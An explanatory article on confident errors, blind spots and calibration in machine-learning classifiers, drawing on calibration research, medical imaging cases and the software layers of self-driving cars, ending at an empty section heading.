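# Confident errors and blind spots in machine-learning models, and their hazards in autonomous driving

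## What a confident error is

A confident error is a wrong prediction to which a machine-learning model assigns a high probability of being right. Much of the research literature calls this an "unknown unknown". Confident errors occur most often on inputs unlike the model's training examples. They also tend to cluster, so a model that mislabels one white dog will probably mislabel many others. A region of similar inputs where they cluster is called a blind spot. Confident errors matter most where software acts on its predictions before a person can check them, as in automated driving. If a car's software misidentifies a pedestrian as something harmless with near-certainty, the parts that choose the car's speed and path get no signal to brake.

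### How a classifier arrives at a probability

Much of the research concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. Nobody writes a classifier's rules by hand. People label a large collection of examples with the right class, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, step by step, until its outputs agree better with the labels. For a new input, the trained model computes one raw score per class. A neural network typically turns these scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total:

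pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here zₖ is the score for class k, pₖ is the resulting probability and n is the number of classes. Suppose a car's classifier has three classes and gives a roadside shape the scores 4, 1 and 0.

| Class | Score | Exponential of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 4 | 54.6 | 93.6% |
| Cyclist | 1 | 2.7 | 4.7% |
| Vehicle | 0 | 1.0 | 1.7% |

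The model's answer is "pedestrian", and its confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its chosen answer, is 93.6%. Softmax always divides a total of 100% among the three classes, even when the object is a shopping trolley, which belongs to none of them.

During training, the penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class. The penalty is about 0.07 if the shape is a pedestrian and about 3.07 if it is a cyclist. Confident mistakes are therefore penalized heavily, but only on examples in the training set. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, training can still reduce the penalty by raising the network's confidence. The network then ends up more confident than its accuracy on new data warrants.

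### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80 of every 100 predictions made at 80% confidence should be right. Guo and colleagues sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence and measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The average of these gaps, with fuller bins given more weight, is the expected calibration error, and zero is perfect. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error of 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for a much older five-layer design.

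A simple method called temperature scaling closed most of that gap. It divides every score by a single number T, chosen on held-out examples, before softmax, and it reduced the 110-layer network's gap to 1.26%. In the roadside example, T = 2 would lower the confidence in "pedestrian" from 93.6% to 73.6%. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the classes, so it doesn't correct any wrong answers.

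The 2017 picture of overconfident networks no longer fits all image classifiers. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a 2021 comparison, found some model families that were both accurate and well calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image models with three established ones and found that the newer models were, if anything, underconfident on familiar images. On corrupted images or harder datasets, though, confidence generally rose relative to accuracy in both groups. Because the newer models started out underconfident, they could absorb some of this rise before becoming overconfident, and one stayed underconfident even under severe changes. Recalibration was less reliable under such changes. For one model, EVA, temperature scaling fitted on familiar images made calibration worse than no correction at the two highest levels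 of corruption. A developer who has checked calibration on familiar data therefore knows rather little about calibration on other data.

Even on familiar data, a well-calibrated model can make confident errors, because calibration is an average over many predictions. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions at 90% confidence and 900 of them are right. It is perfectly calibrated on those predictions, but all 100 mistakes could fall on the 100 pictures of wheelchair users in the set. Engineers call a subset whose members share a feature a "slice". *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) treats calibration and confident errors as separate problems. It calibrates all its classifiers before searching for confident errors, so that the errors it finds will be systematic mistakes and not a by-product of poor calibration.

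### Why ordinary review misses them

A known unknown is a case on which the model reports low confidence. The model may well be wrong, but the error is manageable because low confidence can trigger a check. Aroyo and Paritosh (2021), in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, describe the usual practice of asking a person whether a photo shows a cat when the model's confidence is low, and skipping human review when it is high. Similarly, Guo and colleagues suggest that a car should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its detection network cannot confidently predict whether an obstruction is present.

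A system that sends only low-confidence predictions to human reviewers will miss confident errors, because the confidence score that should trigger a review is wrongly high. Adding reviewers would not change this if they still saw only the low-confidence cases. The threshold that separates confident errors from low-confidence ones, called known unknowns, is also a choice. In their experiments for *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) counted a prediction as confident above 0.65, so a mistake at 0.6 would be a known unknown and one at 0.7 a confident error. An operator who raises the threshold sends reviewers more errors, but also more correct predictions.

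They illustrate how confident errors arise with a classifier for cats and dogs. In its training pictures, all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. Nose shape and whiskers would tell the animals apart, but in these pictures colour also does so perfectly. A model trained on them may come to rely on colour alone. It would then classify a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

Training would not have revealed the fault, because the colour rule makes no errors on the training pictures, and neither would a test set drawn from the same skewed collection. Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested this case with 25,000 cat and dog pictures. They used half for training, and removed from that half every dog that was not black and every cat that was. They used a search method to decide which confident "cat" predictions a person should check. The search repeatedly selected pictures from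 groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, where the errors were concentrated. It selected few white cats, which the model had seen in training and mostly got right.

### Blind spots, unfamiliar inputs and shifted data

Blind spots and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs overlap, but a blind spot is defined by how the model fails, while an OOD input is one that comes from a different source or is of a different kind than the training data. A white dog photographed with the same camera, in the same sort of living room, looks much like the training pictures, and its fur even matches that of the training cats. If the training set had included a few white dogs, too few to outweigh the colour rule, the blind spot could have survived, and the photo would clearly not have been OOD. A charcoal drawing of a black dog is plainly OOD for a model trained on photographs. The model would probably still label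 it "dog", but only because of its colour.

Lakkaraju and colleagues have some evidence that the distinction matters in practice. They compared their method with several others, including two that simply picked the inputs least similar to the training data. Those two were worse at finding confident errors in the cat and dog pictures, even though they had access to the training set and the researchers' own method did not. The result shows that distance from the training data is an unreliable stand-in for error. However, it comes from one experiment with a bias that the researchers planted, so it cannot show how often the distinction matters in real use.

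Distribution shift is a difference between two whole collections of data, the one a model was trained on and the one it receives in use. The same researchers also trained models on Amazon reviews of electronics and tested them on reviews of books. Every book review is in a sense foreign to such a model, but the model can label many of them correctly because plain words of praise mean much the same in both. Shift can also occur without any unfamiliar inputs. If 5% of a car's training scenes show night and its owner then uses it only at night, each scene has counterparts in the training data, but the mix has changed, so a weakness in handling night scenes that affected 5% of scenes now affects all of them.

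### The parts of a driving system

A car's software makes many predictions in sequence, and a confident error in one becomes input to the next. The sequence starts with the sensors. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the driverless-taxi operator Waymo, describes what each type contributes. Lidar measures distance with laser light to capture three-dimensional shape, cameras capture signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view. Many systems also carry a detailed map.

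The software detects objects in the sensor data and assigns each one a class, which is the step most like the classifier above. Tracking links detections of the same object over time to build a history of its movement. Prediction forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a path and speed for the car. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes a control layer that converts that path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. Engineers vary in how they divide these steps. *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of this software, groups detection, tracking and prediction under "perception".

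Separate parts have practical advantages. A team can debug or replace one without rebuilding the others, and can more easily tell which part was at fault after a failure. Their weakness is the information passed between them. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on joining detection and prediction, notes that modules often pass on only a few descriptors, such as position and velocity, and that errors accumulate from stage to stage. Suppose a detector labels a child crouching at the kerb as a traffic cone. The prediction module forecasts that the object will stay still, as a cone would, and the planner steers close past it. Every part after the detector has worked as designed. If the detector was uncertain but passed on only the label, the later parts cannot take that uncertainty into account.

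When a driving system cannot continue normally, who provides the fallback depends on the kind of system. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard source for these terms, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, called driver assistance, the software performs part of the real-time driving task while a human supervises and is supposed to catch its confident errors as they happen. Under the standard, that person remains the driver even if they stop paying attention. At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole task: steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and responding to them. At Level 3, a person need only be ready to take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5, the ADS must be able to bring the vehicle to a safe stop without help, for instance by switching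 on the hazard lights and pulling onto the shoulder.

SAE International names two situations that call for a fallback. One is a failure that keeps the system from doing its job reliably, such as a faulty radar. The other is leaving the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and times for which the maker has approved the system. If the system misclassifies a pedestrian with high confidence on an approved road in clear weather, the software has no sign of either situation, so even an excellent fallback may never start.

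Some newer systems merge some or all of these parts into one network that developers train as a whole, which is called end-to-end learning. The main argument for it is that parts trained separately may not learn what good driving requires. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that a detection module may be trained to improve a score only weakly related to good driving, and that a prediction module may produce forecasts the planner cannot use. Joint training uses errors in the final path to correct the earlier stages. Waymo adds that a collection of small specialised modules became unmaintainable as its service grew.

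The drawback of an end-to-end system is that people find it harder to see why it did what it did, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists among the approach's significant challenges. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warned that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. He has a rival product to defend, and the contrast is less sharp than he suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo's own commercial fleet, like Tesla's, runs on a model trained end to end.

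According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company keeps a readable layer inside the merged model, with explicit objects and road features, and a separate onboard check on every path the model proposes. The check can reject a path that breaks a traffic law or risks a collision. Its protection against a confident error depends on where it gets its information. Waymo calls the check independent, but Waymo's earlier account says that the model's own list of objects supports the validation. If the model has missed a pedestrian and the check relies on that list, both will treat a path through the pedestrian as clear.

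## Why a model can be most certain where it has no data

A standard classifier's confidence reflects how far the top class's score is above the others. That gap can be large even on an input unlike anything in the training data, so confidence doesn't measure how familiar the input is, though people often read it that way.

### Softmax compares only the known classes

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. It gave the roadside shape with scores of 4, 1 and 0 a 93.6% probability of being a pedestrian. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 would give the same probabilities, because subtracting 10 from every score divides every exponential and their total by the same factor. Low scores for all three classes could indicate that the object is none of them, but softmax removes that information.

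A developer can add a fourth class for "anything else", but the network has to learn that class from examples too, and no collection of examples covers everything that might turn up on a road. A mattress on a motorway may look more like the vehicles in the training set than like the examples of "anything else".

### Training rewards wider leads

The training penalty described earlier is called cross-entropy. It is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. With two classes, if the correct class's score leads the other's by g, the penalty is ln(1 + e^(−g)). This is 0.31 for a lead of 1, 0.007 for a lead of 5 and 0.00005 for a lead of 10. A wider lead always lowers the penalty, which never reaches zero. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, doubling all the numbers in its last layer doubles every lead and reduces the total penalty without changing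 any answers.

Guo and colleagues observed the effect in a 110-layer network. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its penalty on those images increased as it got worse at estimating how often it was right. They also found that calibration error rose when they made networks deeper or wider, and when they weakened weight decay, a standard way to keep a network's internal numbers small. They did not claim that these changes caused the miscalibration.

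Training applies the penalty only at the training examples. Everywhere else, the leads are whatever the fitted function happens to produce.

### Scores that grow with distance

Many image networks use a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit). Each unit in the network adds up its weighted inputs, passes on the result if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between zero and a positive output, the whole network reduces to one linear formula. The space of possible inputs therefore splits into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region the score for class k is

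fₖ(x) = vₖ · x + aₖ

Here x is the list of input numbers (for a picture, its pixel values), vₖ is a list of weights for class k in that region, and aₖ is a constant.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) used this structure to prove a theorem. Suppose no two classes have identical weights in any region. Then for almost every input x, the network's confidence on the scaled input αx approaches 100% as the factor α grows without limit. The exceptions take up no volume in the space of inputs. It is hard to imagine a normally trained network violating the condition on the weights. The theorem covers the usual convolutional and residual networks, as well as networks that use leaky ReLU, a common variant of ReLU.

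The proof follows a straight line from the origin out through x. Each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves a region cannot return to it. Because the number of regions is finite, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. In that last region, let k be the class with the largest value of vₖ · x. Two classes can tie for the largest value only at the negligible exceptions, because their weights differ. At the point αx, the lead of class k over any other class j is

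α(vₖ · x − vⱼ · x) + (aₖ − aⱼ)

The bracket multiplied by α is positive, so the lead grows with α. The confidence equals 1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−lead) over the other classes). As α grows, every term in that sum shrinks towards zero, so the confidence approaches 1. The direction of the line determines which class wins, and the input does not have to resemble that class.

Confidence rises quickly in a two-class example. Suppose the model scores "pedestrian" at 1 and "not a pedestrian" at 0, the constants are zero, and the line has already reached its last region.

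| Input | Score for "pedestrian" | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 73% |
| Scaled by 5 | 5 | 99.3% |
| Scaled by 10 | 10 | 99.995% |

Temperature scaling only shifts the effect to larger inputs. With T = 2, confidence at ten times the original input falls to 99.3%, but at twenty times it is back at 99.995%. A rule that rejects low-confidence answers doesn't help either, because these answers have high confidence.

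Other classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, behave differently. In these networks, each training example contributes to the scores by an amount that shrinks with distance from it. Far from all the data, every score is close to zero, so softmax gives each class nearly the same probability, about 33% with three classes. Hein and colleagues proved this too, and described finding a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks as a very important open problem.

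### From the theorem to real pictures

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, usually written as 0 to 1, so a camera never produces an input scaled up by ten. The theorem also doesn't cover transformers, the design behind many newer vision models, because they multiply parts of their input together and so are not piecewise linear. It shows that nothing in a ReLU network forces its confidence to drop on inputs far from the training data, but experiments are needed to measure how confident such a network is on an unfamiliar road scene.

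Hein and colleagues took networks trained on small images and scaled up random noise until each network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor needed was between 1.5 and 28.1, depending on the training set. They then forced the pixel values back into the valid range, and the networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the resulting images. Networks can therefore be highly confident on meaningless input even when its pixel values are valid, although such noise is still far from anything a car would see.

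Their tests with ordinary photographs are more relevant. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten categories, and showed it pictures of other things. As a possible remedy, they trained a second network to report low confidence on noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. The table gives each network's average confidence.

| Pictures shown | Standard network | Network also trained on noise |
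|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 pictures | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |

The standard network was less confident on unfamiliar pictures than on familiar ones, but the drop was far too small. Answers given with 80% confidence should be right four times in five, yet every answer the network gave about a house number was wrong. The remedy worked on noise and carried over to house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on the original task, but it did not help with pictures of classrooms. Hein and colleagues observed that confidence is harder to reduce when the new pictures have a structure more like the training pictures. This is a serious limit for driving, where an unfamiliar object usually appears in an otherwise ordinary street.

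### Measuring and correcting overconfidence

A house number has no right answer among CIFAR-10's ten classes. Where a right answer does exist, researchers can compare confidence with accuracy, usually through the expected calibration error (ECE) described earlier. For n predictions sorted into bins by confidence, the formula is

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. Suppose a model makes 600 predictions at an average confidence of 95%, of which 90% are right, and 400 at 70%, of which 72% are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 2%, or 3.8%. Because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, the figure doesn't reveal whether a model is too confident or too cautious. A low ECE also doesn't make a model useful. If 60% of roadside objects are vehicles, a program that always answers "vehicle, 60%" has an ECE of zero.

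Guo and colleagues measured ECE for networks trained on six image collections and several document collections, and most values fell between 4% and 10%. For temperature scaling, they chose the T that gave the lowest cross-entropy on held-out examples. This lowered the ECE from 9.19% to 1.85% for a network that identifies bird species, and from 5.48% to 1.86% for a 152-layer network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. More elaborate corrections were often worse. One with an adjustable weight for every pair of classes raised the ECE of the 110-layer CIFAR-100 network to 25.49%, because it had too many numbers to fit from too few held-out examples. Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so its success suggests that these networks were overconfident in much the same way across their classes.

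Guo and colleagues stated that the method assumes the training, held-out and test data all come from the same distribution. A developer who chooses T on clear daytime scenes has no reason to expect the same T to work in fog.

### Calibration on corrupted images, and what averaging adds

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested that assumption in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They took networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures and measured their calibration on pictures with 16 types of corruption, such as blur, each at five intensities. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the intensity rose. Temperature scaling worked well under mild corruption, but its calibration error increased significantly as the corruption became more severe.

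A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The networks mostly agree on familiar inputs but may disagree on unfamiliar ones, because training didn't determine what their scores should be there. If three networks give "pedestrian" 98%, 95% and 10%, the average is 68%, low enough for a system to treat the case with caution.

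Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well, so a Bayesian neural network assigns probabilities to the settings and averages their predictions. The exact calculation is impractical for large networks, so researchers approximate it. Variational inference fits a simple distribution to the weights. Monte Carlo dropout repeats the prediction many times, switching off a new random selection of units each time, and averages the results.

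The table shows Ovadia and colleagues' figures for expected calibration error (ECE) across all the corrupted versions of each image set. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the corrupted sets met or exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
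| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Ensembles had the clearest advantage on the worst-calibrated sets. Size did not explain this advantage, since single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals under medium or heavy corruption. Ensembles of only five networks achieved most of the gain, but they still need about five times the computing and storage of one network, which is a considerable demand for a car.

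The Bayesian approximations were less dependable. Variational inference gave the best results on shifted pictures of handwritten digits, but Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on larger problems, and it performed badly on a set of 37 million online advertisements. A version that takes less computation, treating only the network's last layer as uncertain, was no better than an uncorrected network on corrupted CIFAR-10. On the advertisements, temperature scaling left the network worse calibrated under shift than no correction at all.

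Ensembles can still be overconfident. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture of those ten and 60 others. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of the answers they gave at 90% confidence or more were right. Averaging helps only where the members disagree, and members trained on the same data can make the same mistake. In the earlier cat and dog example, every member may learn to classify by colour, and the ensemble will then call a white dog a cat with almost no disagreement among its members.

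Other researchers have disputed whether ensembles improve calibration at all. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, reviewed the conflicting results and ran a larger test, in which ensembles of three were better calibrated under shift than their individual members. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data than applying it after averaging, but worse calibration on familiar data. This is probably because averaging members that disagree lowers confidence, so an ensemble of calibrated members is somewhat too cautious on familiar images and less prone to overconfidence on unfamiliar ones. This may also explain part of the dispute, since a study that measured only familiar data would count the caution as miscalibration.

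### Whether newer and larger models have solved the problem

The networks that Guo, Hein and Ovadia and their colleagues tested are small and old by current standards. Broad pretraining has since made image classifiers less overconfident on data unlike their training data, at least when the new images are not too different from the pretraining data. The evidence that scale alone reduces overconfidence is weaker.

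The best evidence that pretraining helps calibration comes from Roschewitz and colleagues, who trained 420 models on eight tasks. They tested the models on shifts that occur in practice, such as X-rays from a different scanner or wildlife photographs from a different location, rather than on artificial blur or noise. Some models started from random numbers and others from foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. The adapted foundation models were substantially better calibrated on the shifted data, whichever correction method the researchers applied. After a further comparison, the researchers attributed the gain to pretraining and not to the models' larger size.

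They also found a simple correction for single models, which was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the held-out examples used to choose the temperature. Adding about 10% as many photographs as there were held-out examples worked well, and plain temperature scaling with these photographs did at least as well as a method designed specifically for shifted data. However, calibration on familiar images often got worse. The photographs presumably raise the chosen temperature, which would make a model less confident everywhere, including where its confidence was justified. For ensembles, adding them often made calibration worse even on shifted data.

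Hekler and colleagues, who found that the newer models they tested were underconfident on familiar images, also measured calibration on ImageNet-V2, a fresh set of photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure. Compared with ImageNet, ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points for the newer models and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 for the older ones. The newer models' ECE fell because the usual rise in confidence under shift offset their initial underconfidence, not because they had become more reliable.

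That advantage disappeared in a different field. Hekler and colleagues adapted several models, including two of the newer ones, to classify skin lesions from a set of about 10,000 images, and then corrupted the test images. Calibration error once again rose along with the error rate in every model. They concluded that the earlier robustness came from the models' training, particularly pretraining on vast amounts of similar data, rather than from their design. If so, pretraining on ordinary web photographs may offer a driving system less protection with lidar data or infrared images than with daytime street scenes. Whether the benefit holds for a given sensor needs to be tested.

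The effects of model size and the amount of pretraining data are less certain. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, which compared 180 models, found that larger models within a family tended to be slightly worse calibrated on familiar images but better calibrated under shift. It also found that pretraining on more data, from 1.3 million to 12.8 million to 300 million images, consistently made models more accurate but had no consistent effect on their calibration on familiar images. After temperature scaling, one model's ECE was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% for the three datasets. This is compatible with the later finding that pretraining helps, because Roschewitz and colleagues compared models with and without pretraining, and did so under shift. The two studies suggest that starting from a broadly trained model matters more than the number of images it was trained on, although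 neither tested that directly.

Vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together, are among the most broadly trained models. Some of them classify a picture by matching it to written class names. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average ECE of 4.43% for one such model across ten specialised image sets, with no training on those tasks. That is respectable for a model that was right only 74.3% of the time, but the ECE ranged from 1.60% on pictures of everyday objects to 9.12% on satellite images.

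Models that answer questions about pictures have shown much larger calibration errors. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, on 2,000 questions from the standard VQAv2 dataset. Its average confidence was 99.9%, but its accuracy was 55.6%. Every prediction fell in the top confidence bin, so its ECE was about 44%, and a confidence threshold would have done little to separate good answers from bad. A model about a fourteenth of its size had an ECE of 22.8% and spread its confidence over several bins. This comparison doesn't show that greater size worsens calibration, because the two models also differed in design and numerical precision. The paper cautions that the near-constant 99.9% may partly be an artefact of computing confidence from the word probabilities of very short answers.

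A model can also be asked to state its confidence as part of its answer. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested models with four and eight billion parameters and found ECEs of 43.2% and 40.2%, so doubling the size made little difference. A training method from *VL-Calibration* (2026) reduced these to 11.6% and 8.1%. Neither these figures nor the VQAv2 result measures how calibration changes as pictures become less familiar, so they can't establish whether such models handle shift better than older classifiers. They do show that size and broad training alone have not made confidence trustworthy.

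The training method can also teach a model to state confidence figures that match its average accuracy while leaving it nearly as confident when it has misread a picture as when it has read it correctly. This weakness matters for a system that must act on what it sees. In *VL-Calibration*'s manual review of 1,000 answers, the most common cause of wrong answers at relatively high confidence (above 40%) was that the model had misperceived something in the picture or described something that wasn't there. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* tested how far stated confidence depends on the quality of the reasoning behind an answer. Confidence depended least on the quality of the model's account of what it saw, and its overall dependence on reasoning quality became slightly weaker after the calibration training.

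## How gaps in training data become regions of error

Errors cluster because a model applies the same learned rule to similar inputs, and training corrects that rule only where an example exposes a mistake. If the training data contains no white dogs, nothing corrects the rule for them, so the model may misclassify the whole group.

Five kinds of gap can produce a region of error. A kind of case may be absent from the training data, or present but rare. The model may learn a background cue in place of the feature that matters. The right label may be missing from the model's list of classes, or the data may lack a fact needed to determine the answer. The distinction matters because more data of the same sort can help with rare cases but not with a missing label. Most of the studies below show where errors cluster, but they did not record the model's confidence.

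### Absent and rare cases

Researchers can test how a missing kind of example affects a model by removing it from the training data on purpose. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) did this with CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. The researchers built a classifier to separate photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions in LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They then trained one copy of CLIP on 57 million photographs and another on 57 million LAION pictures chosen at random, of which roughly 8% to 14% were renditions.

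On new photographs, the two copies did about equally well, at 39.7% and 37.0%. On renditions, the copy trained only on photographs got 17.8% right, and the copy trained on the mixed collection got 39.6%. With hundreds of classes, 17.8% is far above chance, so training on photographs helped with drawings, but less than half as much as training on the mixed collection.

Rare cases are harder to study, because a broad label often hides them. The label "hip fracture" covers breaks that look quite different on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call such unrecognised subsets "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). A radiologist on the team sorted 643 hip fractures by location and appearance, and the team checked how many of each type an existing model had caught. It caught 98.1% overall,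 but only 91.1% of cervical fractures (13% of the total) and 90.0% of subtle ones (6%). The miss rate in each of those two groups was more than four times the overall rate.

Rarity alone doesn't produce a blind spot, though. The team also trained a network to sort X-rays of limbs into normal and abnormal, and measured it by AUC, the chance that it scores a random abnormal X-ray above a random normal one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Metal hardware was the rarest of the labelled abnormalities, yet the network's AUC for it was 0.98, compared with 0.91 overall. For degenerative joint disease, the most common, the AUC was 0.76. The signs of joint disease are subtle, and the original labels had marked only 60% of such cases as abnormal, so even a large group can lack reliable examples.

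### A treatment that stood in for the disease

A spurious cue is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but doesn't reliably do so elsewhere. Fur colour was a spurious cue in the cat and dog experiment, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues mention another, snow, in a system that calls any canine in the snow a wolf. They found a more dangerous example in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. One of its 14 labels is pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air escaping into the space around the lung. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray.

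A radiologist reviewed an existing network's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then labeled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share of the model's positive answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |

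The AUC for all cases together was 0.87, close to the published figure for this kind of model, and did not show the split between patients with and without drains. About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so a network could do well on most of them by detecting the drains. Diagnosis matters most for the patients without drains, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign.

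The main problem here was the cue that the drains provided, and the shortage of untreated cases made it worse. The evidence that the network relied on the drains is indirect, however, because the researchers compared groups of patients and did not edit the drains out of the images. Some of the difference between the groups could arise because untreated cases are harder to see.

### A label the model does not have

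*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) gives the example of showing a dinosaur to a model trained on CIFAR-10. As with the house numbers described earlier, every answer the model can give is wrong. The developer has to add a class or give the model some way to decline to answer. More pictures of the ten existing classes would not help and might well make the model more confident in its wrong answer.

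### A fact that nobody recorded

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One system produced rules that people could read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, although doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor.

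*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the rule reflected a true pattern. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Caruana (2017) added in a lecture that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

The 2015 study reused one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. It describes each patient by 46 features, from age and blood pressure to chest X-ray findings, but none records how intensively the hospital treated the patient. This left a gap, because the admission decision depended on who would die without the usual care, while the data recorded only who died after receiving it.

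An ordinary test could not expose the error, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. A model that correctly treated asthma as dangerous would have scored worse. Caruana and colleagues used a newer kind of model that adds up a separate, readable contribution from each feature and from a few pairs of features. They trained it on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on the other 4,352. Its AUC of 0.857 was the highest of the five methods they compared, and it also treated asthma as lowering risk.

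More records from the same hospitals would only have reinforced the pattern. Correcting it with data would have required withholding intensive care from people with asthma, which Caruana noted would be unethical. The team could instead delete the asthma term from the readable model, or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. The members of the original project could have repaired their neural networks too, but they decided not to use them, although these were their most accurate models, because they worried about similar patterns they could not see, such as a rule that pregnancy lowers risk. They had reason to worry, since the newer model also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect the same cause.

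The explanation came from doctors' knowledge of hospital practice. The dataset cannot confirm it, for the same reason that the models went wrong. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-hand account published by AAAS, reports that the doctors thought the pattern was "probably" real. Whether the asthma rule counts as an error also depends on what the model is for. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2022) described the unrepaired model as correct for an insurer, who needs to know how patients fare under the usual care.

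### What an average conceals

Suppose a model has a 50% error rate on 1% of cases and a 2% error rate on the rest. In a test of 10,000 cases, it makes 50 errors on the 100 cases in the weak region and 198 on the other 9,900. With 248 errors in total, its accuracy is 97.5%, compared with 98% if its error rate were 2% everywhere. A region where the model is wrong half the time therefore lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, even though it accounts for a fifth of all the errors.

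In a test of only 1,000 cases, the slice would contain about ten. Overall accuracy would vary by about half a percentage point from one random test set to another, so the loss could easily be mistaken for random variation.

Reporting accuracy separately for each slice solves the problem only when somebody has thought of the slice and recorded which cases belong to it. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that the standard medical audit sorts cases by recorded categories and so misses weaknesses tied to image properties that hospitals don't log. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that training methods meant to protect the worst-served group also require the groups to be known or approximated. Algorithms can search for unlabelled slices, but a person still has to judge the results.

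### Equal scores, different behaviour

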